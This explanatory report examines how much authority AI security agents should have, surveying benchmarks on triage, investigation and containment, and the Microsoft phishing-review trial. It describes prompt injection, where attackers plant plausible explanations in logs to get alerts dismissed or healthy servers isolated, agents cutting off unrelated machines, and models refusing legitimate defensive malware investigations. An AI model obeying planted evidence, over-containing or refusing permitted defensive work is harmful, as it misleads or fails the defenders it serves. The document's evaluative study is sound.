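# Evidence, audit trails and accountability for autonomous enterprise security systems

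## What is an autonomous enterprise security system, and why is its authority disputed?

An autonomous enterprise security system is software that defends an organisation's computers, accounts and networks, and does some of this work without a person approving each step. It may read a warning, search for more evidence, classify the activity as an attack and disconnect an infected laptop from the network. The current generation runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Even sceptics in the field mostly accept that such software is useful for gathering evidence. The dispute is over its authority, meaning the actions the organisation permits it to take.

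### One alert, from detection to containment

Suppose someone in an accounts department opens an attachment that looks like an invoice. The file starts a script that contacts a server the company has never dealt with. Each computer has an endpoint tool, a program that records what runs there and blocks known attacks. The tool raises an alert, which is a notice that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be about harmless activity. The endpoint tool also sends its records to the log platform, which practitioners call a SIEM (security information and event management). The log platform gathers records from computers, sign-in systems, email and firewalls so that people can search them in one place, and it raises its own alerts.

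The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the in-house or hired team that watches for attacks and responds to them. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which reports a survey for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that endpoint alerts trigger a response at 86% of respondents' teams, log platform alerts at 78% and user reports at 77%.

An analyst first triages the alert, which means deciding whether to dismiss or escalate it. Escalation leads to an investigation into whether the script stole a password, whether the same file reached other people, and whether the employee's account has signed in from an unusual place. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour collecting such evidence before making a judgement.

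The next step is containment, which stops the attack from spreading. For a single infected laptop, the usual choice is host isolation, in which the endpoint tool blocks all of the machine's network connections except its link to the SOC. This cuts the script off from its server and the company's other machines, but it also prevents the employee from working until someone lifts the isolation.

A security agent is an AI system that does much of this work by choosing its own steps. It receives the alert, runs a query, reads the result, picks the next query and stops when it has enough evidence for a verdict. If it has permission, it can also trigger the isolation.

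### How an agent differs from older automation

Security software was acting without human approval for each action long before language models. Firewalls drop traffic automatically, and orchestration tools have run playbooks for years. Playbooks are fixed sequences such as "if the endpoint tool reports this type of malware, isolate the machine and open a ticket". The person who writes a playbook rule also authorises the action it specifies, and a colleague can read the rule and predict what will happen.

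An agent investigates without a script written in advance and chooses among possible responses according to what it finds. Slankamenac concludes that someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do without asking. This flexibility also creates a weakness that a firewall rule does not have. The agent reads emails, tickets and logs, some of which attackers can write, and it may follow text planted there as an instruction. This attack is known as prompt injection.

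Marketing blurs the difference between automated and autonomous security systems. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) borrows the distinction from robotics, where an automated system executes predefined tasks and an autonomous one adapts to situations its designers did not foresee. He warns that buyers who believe a product is autonomous may reduce oversight just when they need it. His main example is XBOW, a product that tests systems by attacking them. Its maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the company's security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. XBOW is an offensive tool, but vendors of defensive tools also call their products autonomous.

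### Five levels of autonomy

The word "autonomous" is too coarse to base decisions on, so it is more useful to divide security systems into five levels according to who acts and who can stop the action.

| Level | Who does what | The infected laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | People investigate and act | An analyst reads the logs and isolates the laptop |
| Advisory | The agent recommends; a person acts | The agent suggests isolation; the analyst opens the endpoint tool and does it |
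| Approved | The agent acts once a person approves that action | The agent prepares the isolation and carries it out when the analyst clicks to approve |
| Bounded | The agent acts alone within preset limits | The agent isolates the laptop at once, because the limits allow it to isolate staff laptops, up to five an hour; a server would need approval |
| Independent | The agent acts on its own judgement; people learn of it afterwards, if at all | The agent isolates the laptop, or a server, or a whole office, and the analyst reads about it the next morning |

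An advisory agent and an approved agent look alike to an analyst because a person decides each case, but only the approved agent has a working permission to isolate machines. A fault in the approval step can therefore turn a bad recommendation into an outage. With a bounded agent, someone accountable sets the limits, or action envelope, once for many cases instead of judging each one.

The levels describe how much autonomy an agent is allowed, not how capable it is. A junior doctor, similarly, may be able to perform an operation but not be allowed to do it unsupervised. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, uses separate scales for what an agent can technically do and the autonomy it is allowed. The agent's capability sets the maximum autonomy it can be given, and reviewers choose a lower level if they judge the risk unacceptable.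 A very capable agent may therefore get less autonomy than a modest one working on a narrow task.

The ExxonMobil scale is coarser than the one above for the actions that most of the security argument is about. Its middle level covers both actions that a person approves and unapproved actions that someone can reverse or mitigate. It therefore doesn't separate the two options in the dispute over host isolation, which is about whether being able to reconnect a laptop later is a good enough substitute for asking first.

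A product can have different levels of autonomy for different actions. The same agent might close phishing reports on its own, isolate laptops within set limits, and need approval to disable an administrator's account. An agent also exercises authority when it dismisses an alert, even though this makes no visible change.

### The case for more authority

Attackers often move faster than a person can approve a response. The usual measure of their speed is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The average had been 48 minutes a year earlier, according to Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos* (2026).

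There are reasons to be cautious about both numbers. As Expansión explains, the 29-minute average covers only incidents in which CrowdStrike saw the intruder move to another machine, so it excludes intruders who never did. CrowdStrike did not attribute the 27-second case to AI. The company also sells products that respond quickly.

Another much-quoted number comes from *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business (Kutscher, 2026). The median time between one criminal group gaining access and a second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now often installs the second's malware during the initial infection. The 22 seconds is not the time an attacker takes to do damage, but security teams can no longer leave a routine malware alert in a queue on the assumption that nothing serious will follow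 for hours. Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a 2026 attack, traced by CrowdStrike, on an Argentine healthcare organisation. Defences blocked an AI agent's first attempt, but it switched tactics 29 seconds later. Seventeen minutes after that, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack or reuse) from the server that controls the organisation's accounts.

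The most useful example for the question of authority is a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, in which attackers broke into the ticketing system and used AI agents to do the rest. The Russian-language article *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026) reports that the institute's team needed 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and nine more hours to contain it. Faster detection would therefore have saved at most 19 minutes. The 19-hour figure does not separate time spent waiting for permission from time spent working out what had happened, and giving an agent wider authority would shorten only the waiting.

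The other argument for autonomy is analysts' workload. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells AI for this work, reports that investigating an alert takes about 75 minutes on average. At that rate, an analyst can investigate about six alerts in an eight-hour shift, and each investigation takes more than twice as long as CrowdStrike's average breakout time. Respondents who had deployed AI reported cutting investigation time by about a third on average. That would raise the number to about nine alerts per shift, but if a person must still sign off every case, each investigation would still take longer than the average breakout.

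Speed is a good argument for letting an agent take a few quick, reversible actions, but a much weaker one for giving it general independence, because only containment has to be faster than the attacker. Isolating a laptop also does not always help. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) describes criminals who tricked employees by telephone, took over their sign-in accounts and moved on to cloud services. In one intrusion, they went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes. Stopping such an attack means disabling an account, which can lock a person out of everything at once.

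### The case against

A mistaken containment can cause the same harm as an attack. If an agent isolates the server that takes orders, the company stops taking orders, whether or not there was an intruder. Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept false positives in one or two percent of automatic actions, where the system mistakes harmless activity for an attack and somebody has to reverse its response by hand. This is a proposed tolerance rather than a measured error rate. At two percent, a thousand isolations would cut off 20 healthy machines, which would be a nuisance if they were laptops and possibly a disaster if they were hospital servers.

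Practitioners are least comfortable letting AI confirm that a threat is real, a judgement on which isolation depends. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, asked them which tasks they were confident AI could decide without a person. Only 30% chose confirming threats, against 49% for classifying them. The survey also found that 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025, and about two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year. These figures reflect opinions and recollections, and measuring an error rate would require tests.

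An agent's mistake is harder to notice when it dismisses a real attack than when it wrongly takes a laptop offline. An employee who loses access will call the help desk within minutes, but nobody calls about an attack that the agent has closed as harmless. Kutscher reports that the median intrusion Mandiant investigated in 2025 had run for 14 days before anyone detected it, up from 11 the year before. For cyber espionage, the median was 122 days. These figures show how long a missed attack can run, though AI agents were not to blame for the delays.

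Many organisations would not know if their agent was missing attacks. Bromiley found that only 25% track recall, the share of real threats the AI catches. 45% track time and cost savings, but a tool can do well on those by closing alerts quickly, even if it closes them wrongly.

In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo of the security firm BlueVoyant adds a practical objection. When a logging system breaks and months of records are missing, someone has to understand the gap and reconstruct events, and he does not think automated systems can do that alone. BlueVoyant sells a service in which people remain in charge, so its commercial interest is the opposite of CrowdStrike's. Petrillo also claims that false negatives, real attacks that the system dismisses or misses, are too harmful to accept. This argument is incomplete because an overloaded SOC already leaves alerts unread, which has the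 same effect as dismissing them. The agent should be compared with what happens to those alerts now.

### How much authority organisations grant in 2026

AI is now common in security, but AI with the authority to make changes is much less so. In Bromiley's survey, 78% of respondents used AI in their security strategy. Of those users, 7% called their deployment fully autonomous, meaning it runs with very little oversight, while 54% were still experimenting or had deployed tools they did not consider essential. The 7% is a rough guide because the question mixed oversight with importance, so the 11% who chose "mission-critical" could not also choose "fully autonomous".

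Automated incident response stood at 39%. That figure covers both agents that wait for human approval and agents that act without it, so it can overstate how much authority the agents have. Bromiley found that 37% of respondents were confident in incident-response decisions made without human interaction.

Managed providers, the outside companies that run monitoring and response for customers, have gone further. Aaron Bugal of Sophos, which serves more than 60,000 such customers, told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of its cases. Some protective measures, such as stopping a user from opening new sessions, can begin before the investigation ends. For essential systems, he wants a person to be able to review or interrupt the action. So the widest authority these systems now use seems to be closing cases, where mistakes are hardest to see.

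Designers of research systems in a neighbouring field have shown the same caution. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 language-model systems for running online services. Fourteen gave advice, six could investigate but not make changes, and two could make changes within tight limits.

### Where the survey figures come from

Vendors repeat a few survey statistics about AI in security operations centers (SOCs), and sometimes change their meaning. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning, though only 36% have made it part of a defined SOC workflow. The software company Elastic, promoting the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), reported the first figure as 79% of SOCs, but several respondents may work in the same SOC. Swimlane, in *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*, subtracted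 the 63% who reported shortcomings from 100 and concluded that only 37% trust AI. Bromiley did not report this, and people who see a tool's faults may still trust it for some jobs.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of organisations have adopted AI for cybersecurity. The most common use was phishing detection, at 52%, so the 77% figure is little evidence of how much authority these systems have.

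The boldest claims come from Splunk, which sells a log platform. Its article *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale* (Mitra) reports that 65% of organisations already use agentic AI in security operations, 56% believe they can have a fully autonomous SOC within three years, and 84% describe their approach as AI-assisted or AI-augmented. These figures come from *The Dream Is Real*, a report by the research firm Omdia that Splunk offers to its readers. *The Agentic SOC* (DeMattia and Gruber, 2026), based on a survey Omdia ran for Google, found only 31% using agentic AI in production. The first survey's "using" can include pilots, which may partly explain the gap.

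People also still cite an older Splunk survey finding that 11% of security leaders trust AI completely for mission-critical tasks. Frontier Enterprise's *Only 1 in 10 security leaders trust AI for mission-critical tasks* dates the answers to late 2024, before most current products existed. Splunk's own account of the survey (2025) stressed the 61% who trust AI somewhat.

| Figure | Source | Who answered | Who paid or published |
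|---|---|---|---|
| 79% use AI | Crowley | 444 people in monitoring or security operations | SANS Institute; sponsor Horizon3.ai |
| 63% report significant shortcomings | Bromiley | 536 IT and security professionals, all at organisations using or planning to use AI | SANS Institute; sponsor Backslash |
| 77% have adopted AI | World Economic Forum | 804 executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector leaders, August to October 2025 | The Forum, with the consultancy Accenture |
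| 65% use agentic AI | Omdia | 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals | Splunk distributes the report |
| 31% use it in production | DeMattia and Gruber | 300 North American practitioners and SOC managers who work with AI | Google |
| 11% trust AI completely | Frontier Enterprise | 2,058 security leaders in nine countries, October to December 2024 | Splunk, with Oxford Economics |

The choice of respondents probably matters more than sponsorship, which does not by itself make a figure false. Bromiley's sample excludes organisations with no interest in AI, and Google's excludes practitioners who have nothing to do with it, so both probably overstate adoption across all companies. None of these surveys included a question about which actions the system may take without approval, which would settle the matter.

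### What a buyer has to settle

Before a company lets an agent isolate its machines, it needs to know how often the agent would cut off a healthy machine or dismiss a real attack, based on the company's own alerts. It also needs to know whether it can limit the agent, so that the order-taking server stays online even when the agent concludes that it should be taken offline. If something goes wrong, the company needs to know whether an investigator can reconstruct what the agent saw, what it did and who had allowed it. It also needs to know who is responsible for the outcome, because the vendor, the managed provider and the company's own security chief may each blame another.

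Slankamenac proposes that before an agent goes live, the company should be able to list the systems the agent can access and the points at which the agent must hand over to a person. A company that can give only vague answers has not yet defined the agent's authority.

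## How accurately do these systems judge alerts and contain attacks in tests?

In tests, security agents often find a real attack when they investigate thoroughly, but they tend to close alerts too early, and those that can disconnect machines also disconnect healthy ones. Dismissing a real alert lets the attack continue. An agent investigating a known break-in may name the malware correctly but miss the hidden account the attacker will use to return. An agent with containment tools may do all of this correctly and then take the wrong server offline. A good score on one of these abilities is weak evidence about the others, so it makes sense to examine them separately. The main public tests use staged or simulated attacks, and some evaluate models that are more than a year old.

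### Triage

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a triage test called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded logs covering a staged attack on a company network through a working log platform. The agent receives one of the resulting alerts, searches the logs for any other information it needs, and either dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack.

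The study compared five common agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The simplest design makes up to three searches, then answers. The others search for longer, take a majority vote over three investigations, or review their own answer before giving it. The simplest design missed the fewest attack alerts, 40.4%. The worst, which writes and answers its own checking questions, missed 70.2% while processing more than six times as much text per alert.

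The majority-vote design sent the smallest share of alerts to analysts in the test, 8.5%, but missed 54.2% of the attack alerts, so analyst hours saved are not enough on their own to compare designs.

In many of the missed attacks, the transcripts show an agent searching for activity around the alert, finding nothing, and treating the empty result as reassurance. But the agent may have searched the wrong machine or the wrong ten-minute window. The design that searches step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. This habit is hard to notice in daily use because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, agents that closed an alert after only empty searches were right 937 times and wrong 211 times.

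Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. One design reversed 95 of its decisions on review, and 79 of those reversals turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 74 of the 95, the agent had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted what it already had. The design with the checking questions corrected 25 decisions but changed 132 from right to wrong.

Four of the five designs also gathered less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. They should have done the reverse, because a wrong dismissal is harder to notice than a wrong escalation.

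Tsegai and colleagues then built a sixth design, AIDA, to correct these tendencies. A "Strategist" gathers evidence and commits to a proposed verdict. An "Adversary", which sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, argues against it. A "Judge" then decides the case or sends it back for more evidence. The Judge needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than the other designs did.

AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts (seven of 225) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. The other designs, tested on the same alerts with the same model, escalated 8.5 to 14.0%, so AIDA gives analysts more to read. But attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, and only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts reached an analyst. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

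It isn't clear that the argument between the roles produced this gain. In a smaller run on 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the full design. The other roles cut the number of false alarms from about five to one, and the difference in overall score was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, and the design records a search that finds nothing as an open question instead of a sign of safety. I think the better instructions probably produced most of the gain.

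The alert sample is a bigger problem, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and neither rule fired on anything harmless. A one-line instruction to escalate alerts from those two rules and dismiss everything else would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, which beats AIDA. The 3.1% therefore mostly measures whether an agent can recognise noisy scanning of a website. The shortcut would probably fail at a real company, where broken links and faulty software can cause the same errors. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, which included two from an attacker gaining administrator rights, the kind a company would least want to miss. Five alerts are too few to give a rate.

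A second scenario gives somewhat better evidence, because it has different attacks and only 20 of its 337 alerts (about 6%) are real. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and raised two false alarms. Both scenarios come from the same collection of recordings, so neither shows how well AIDA would work on another company's logs.

The result also depends on the model. Inside AIDA, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as Qwen, caught only 9% of the attack alerts. A vendor can therefore change its product's error rate just by swapping the model.

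### Triage with a newer model

GPT-4.1 is an older model, so its miss rates may overstate those of current products. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 and a smaller Gemini model in a simulated company of 200 people. Ordinary detection software combined weak signals from many logs into alerts, and the language model decided which alerts the analysts saw. In one two-day run, the detection software found 39 attacks. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but Gemini 4 left no open alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, and the smaller model left none for 17.

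Canale counts whole attacks here, while Tsegai and colleagues count alerts. One attack often sets off several alerts, and an analyst needs only one of them to find it, so a miss rate per alert can overstate the share of attacks an agent would miss.

Canale got much better results by leaving the model less to decide. In his full system, fixed rules send the most serious alerts to analysts, and the model may close the rest only when it reports high confidence. Over three simulated runs, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of what the model concluded. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and helped cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, but it missed four attacks in three new runs.

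The fixed rules explain only part of the result. The full system also connects alerts about linked people and machines, so an attack usually had another open alert when the model closed one. In one run, this better detection stage raised the share of all attacks that still had an open alert after Gemini 4's triage from 37% to 67%. The confidence requirement also works only if the model reports its confidence accurately. Some small models that Canale trained for the job reported 90% confidence in every answer, so the requirement stopped none of them.

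A triage agent can't catch an attack that never raised an alert, and a vendor's triage score excludes such attacks. Canale's system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types he had tuned its rules to detect, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

### Investigation and repair

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an incident-response agent built by their employer, Amazon Web Services. They took 129 patterns from real incident records, turned them into 794 cases in cloud accounts, and had security engineers list what a thorough investigation should find. The agent recognised 97.1% of the 475 attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of the 319 false alarms, accepting 85 as real.

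Begimher and colleagues compare this with human analysts, who they say detect 85 to 90% of attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. By those figures, the agent would be better than people at catching attacks and about equal at rejecting false alarms. However, they attribute the human figures to "SOC operational data" without giving a citation or sample size, and they don't report testing any analysts on the same 794 cases. A vendor therefore shouldn't present the comparison as a measurement of the agent against people.

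Some of the agent's reported figures are also inconsistent. The false-alarm rejection rates for the four attack categories combine to about 69%, not the reported 73.4%. The researchers also report more attack cases with at least five new findings (68.4%) than with at least three (64.6%), which is impossible. They don't name the model behind the agent, so an outsider would struggle to repeat the test.

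The agent rejected 82.7% of false alarms about misconfigured systems but only 47.8% of those about malicious files. Its logs recorded actions in the cloud account but not what ran inside each machine, so it often lacked the evidence to show that a file was harmless. Even in its best alert category, it found only 41.9% of the evidence that the engineers expected beyond the alert itself. An agent can therefore correctly identify an attack without establishing how far it went, which a person needs to know before deciding what to isolate.

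Models have performed worse on harder investigations. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a test built from exercises for training junior analysts. The best of the 11 models tested answered every question correctly in only eight of 25 incidents. On questions about the contents of a computer's memory, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from about 87% in easy cases to 33% in hard ones.

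Newer models do much better on guided questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on a public Splunk exercise with 31 scored questions about two attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%. But the agent received background from earlier questions for 23 of the 31, and hints after wrong answers. The exercise is also old, and some models could recall a substantial share of the answers without opening the logs. More computing effort alone helped little. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

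Repair seems to be harder than diagnosis. For *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a team from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology attacked ten cloud computers and saved copies of their disks. They then had 23 models report what had happened and write a cleanup plan. Only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions had triggered alerts, so the models had to find the rest on the disk. No model achieved complete detection and repair on any of the computers. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, with 79.0% of the points for detection and 65.7% for planning.

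Every model did worse on planning than on detection. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 36.0% on planning and 70.7% on detection. The models usually proposed a correct first step, such as stopping the malicious program, but left out later ones, such as changing the passwords that the attacker had stolen. In detection, they were worse at finding the attacker's ways of getting back in (58.8% on average) than at finding things like malware and malicious connections (75.4%). A conventional scanner scored 2.1% and 43.6% on these two detection tasks, so an agent that misses some things may still be a large improvement on what a company has.

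The planning scores rate only the written plan and do not depend on anyone carrying it out, so a plan that scores well could still break the business service it was meant to save. Three of the 23 AI models under test also served as the graders, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between models.

Agents may also refuse the work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten computers, which a self-spreading software package had infected, and its average excludes that computer. In the Splunk exercise, Kassianik and colleagues recorded refusals by Claude Fable 5 in five of 93 attempts. Model makers try to stop their models from helping attackers, and a defender's question about malware can look much like an attacker's. A buyer should find out what happens to an alert when the model refuses to investigate it, since the alert could drop out of the queue and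 be missed.

### Containment

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests whether models can contain a simulated attack. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, opens data and tries to steal it. The model has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains or reset user accounts. The attacker keeps advancing unless the model contains the attack. Barnes scores containment by the model's actions, not its final report.

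The January 2026 results cover four models from the second half of 2025, each tested on 40 incidents. The models made at least one wrong containment in 45 to 82.5% of incidents, depending on the model. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they also cut off unrelated things.

The 45 to 82.5% is the share of incidents with at least one wrong action, so an agent that isolates the infected laptop and one healthy laptop counts the same as an agent that isolates ten healthy ones. Barnes also reports a ratio of wrong to correct actions of 0.42 to 0.44, or roughly four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. He also found that the models had looked up trustworthy evidence about a machine, domain or account before acting on it for only 37.5 to 54.2% of their containment actions, so some of the correct actions were lucky guesses.

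Every incident in the simulator contains a real attack, so OpenSec doesn't measure whether an agent would isolate a machine over an ordinary false alarm, which is the situation a SOC faces most often.

Barnes does not penalise an agent for failing to contain an attack, and he caps the penalty for wrong actions. An agent can therefore earn a high total score by cutting off almost everything, and he warns that the total is not enough to decide on deployment. By contrast, an agent can lower its wrong-containment rate by doing nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of the four, at 45%. But Barnes's follow-up, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), reports that the model took no containment action in 15 of its 40 incidents, and that the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all 15.

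The follow-up brings the number of models to eight. The last column of this table excludes incidents in which a model never acted.

| Model | Incidents with any containment (of 40) | Incidents with a wrong containment | Wrong share when the model acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 77% |
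| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 98% |

By this measure, Sonnet 4.5 is no more careful than DeepSeek v3.2 and differs mainly in acting less often. The two newest Claude models in the table contained something in every incident and also made the most mistakes, so a newer model is not necessarily safer with containment tools. Sonnet 4.6 looked up evidence before 72.2% of its actions, a larger share than any other model, but still made a wrong containment in 37 incidents.

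These results date from February 2026 at the latest, before Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4, and may not hold for current models. With 40 incidents per model, a measured rate of 45% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 60%. The test settings may also have limited the models' performance. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, lists a limit of 600 tokens (a few hundred words) per answer and no request for extended reasoning. Commercial products usually add further checks, but a buyer would need evidence that those checks work.

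A more recent simulation by Canale also compares automatic containment with human review of every alert. Automatic containment stopped 17 attacks, at a median of 8.9 minutes, and needed six reviews a day. Human review stopped 32 attacks, at a median of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. The median for human review was about the same as the average breakout time that CrowdStrike reported, while the median for automatic containment was well below it.

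Two of the 16 automatic actions each day, or about 12%, hit harmless activity. Slankamenac suggested that leaders might tolerate one or two percent. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

### Evidence that attackers write

Attackers write part of what a security agent reads, which makes prompt injection possible. The agent can't avoid reading this material because it is often the main evidence of the attack.

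Barnes put planted text into every OpenSec scenario and counted a violation when an agent used something from that text in a tool call. For the four models in the January results, obvious attempts succeeded in 0 to 7% of incidents, complex ones in 0 to 10%, and text written to fit its surroundings in 15 to 25%. In the February runs, this last type succeeded in 42.5% of incidents for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even a log search for a planted name seems to count as a violation, so these are not rates of harmful action.

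A persistent attacker can get more attacks dismissed than fixed text can. Canale simulated an attacker that saw the model's verdict after each attempt and tried again. Among attacks that the smaller Gemini model had not already dismissed, the attacker got 22% dismissed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% of cases at the first attempt, and the total was still 17% after four. A real attacker wouldn't normally see the verdict, but still being connected an hour later would strongly suggest that the attack had been dismissed.

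The texts that worked were plausible innocent explanations, so a filter that searches for commands would miss them. Canale's full system lost none of the seven attacks that the simulated attacker targeted. Each attack had also raised an alert that the attacker could not influence. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an agent should not close an alert solely on evidence that the suspect could have written.

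The same weakness can also lead an agent to cut off healthy systems, and Barnes warns that attackers may plant evidence to make this happen. An attacker could then stop a company from taking orders by tricking the agent into treating the order server as compromised, without breaking into it.

### From test scores to a real alert queue

Attacks make up a far larger share of alerts in most of these tests than in a real SOC, so at the same error rates, more of a real SOC's escalations would be false alarms. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 50 are real attacks, and its agent performs as Amazon's did in SIR-Bench. The agent would catch about 49 of the attacks. It would also wrongly escalate 26.6% of the 9,950 harmless alerts, or about 2,650, so only about one in 55 escalations would be a real attack.

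In SIR-Bench, where 60% of the cases were attacks, about 84% of the agent's escalations were correct. The agent in the example judges alerts just as well, but a much larger share of its alerts are harmless, so more of its escalations are false alarms.

| Real attacks among 10,000 alerts | Caught | Missed | False escalations | Escalations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (close to SIR-Bench) | 5,826 | 174 | 1,064 | 85% |
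| 500 | about 485 | about 15 | 2,527 | 16% |
| 50 | about 49 | 1 or 2 | about 2,650 | 2% |

The agent in the bottom row would still be useful for sorting alerts. At the 75 minutes per investigation that Prophet Security reports, analysts would need about 3,400 hours to investigate the alerts it escalated, compared with 12,500 hours for all 10,000. However, nobody would look at one or two of the attacks.

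If each escalation triggered containment, the same agent would carry out about 2,650 wrong containments to stop 49 attacks, so 98% of its actions would be mistakes. To keep mistakes down to 2% of actions, it could make only one wrong containment among all 9,950 harmless alerts, which means rejecting 99.99% of false alarms instead of 73.4%. AIDA's false-alarm rate in ALERT-BENCH is much lower but still too high to meet that target, because it would produce about 117 wrong containments for 48 correct ones.

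The 50 real attacks are an assumption, and each company would have to count its own. Tsegai and colleagues note that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day at large scale and that only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises, so 50 in 10,000 is not unreasonably low. The example is probably too harsh in other ways. The false alarms in SIR-Bench were deliberately suspicious, and many everyday alerts should be easier for an agent to reject. Several alerts may also concern the same laptop, which the agent can isolate only once. A sensible company would also require stronger evidence to isolate a machine than to show an alert to an analyst.

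The mix of alerts also affects the result from Canale's simulation, where two of 16 automatic actions were wrong. The simulated company has only 200 employees but suffers 35 to 49 attacks a day. A real company of that size would have far fewer attacks for the agent to contain correctly, but the harmless activity that triggered the wrong actions would continue, so a larger share of the agent's actions would probably be wrong.

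## Does human review catch the system's mistakes?

Security agents still dismiss real attacks and disconnect healthy machines, so the usual safeguard is a person who checks what the agent proposes, which only works if that person notices the agent's mistakes. In a randomised trial at Microsoft, analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught about half of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, while analysts who saw no verdict caught five in six. Few studies have tested this. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes human oversight as the least evaluated safeguard, although researchers propose it more often than any other.

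### Microsoft's phishing trial

Staff at a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft sells an agent that sorts these reports. Bono, a Microsoft employee, tested the agent with 167 professional security analysts from outside the company (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, 2025).

Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it classified as malicious first. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without verdicts, and did not know that an AI had sorted the queue. He paid more to analysts who were fast and accurate, and a caught malicious email earned four times as many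 points as a correctly cleared harmless one. He dropped 13 responses that scored below 40%.

Each analyst judged 25 emails from a pool of only 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted mistakes by reversing its verdict on some emails and replacing its explanation with a plausible one for the opposite conclusion. Every queue contained one malicious email shown with a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email shown with a "malicious" verdict. Bono also told the aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% of the time.

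| Email | Analysts wrong, verdict shown | Analysts wrong, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent right | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, agent wrongly accused it | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrongly cleared it | 46% | 17% |

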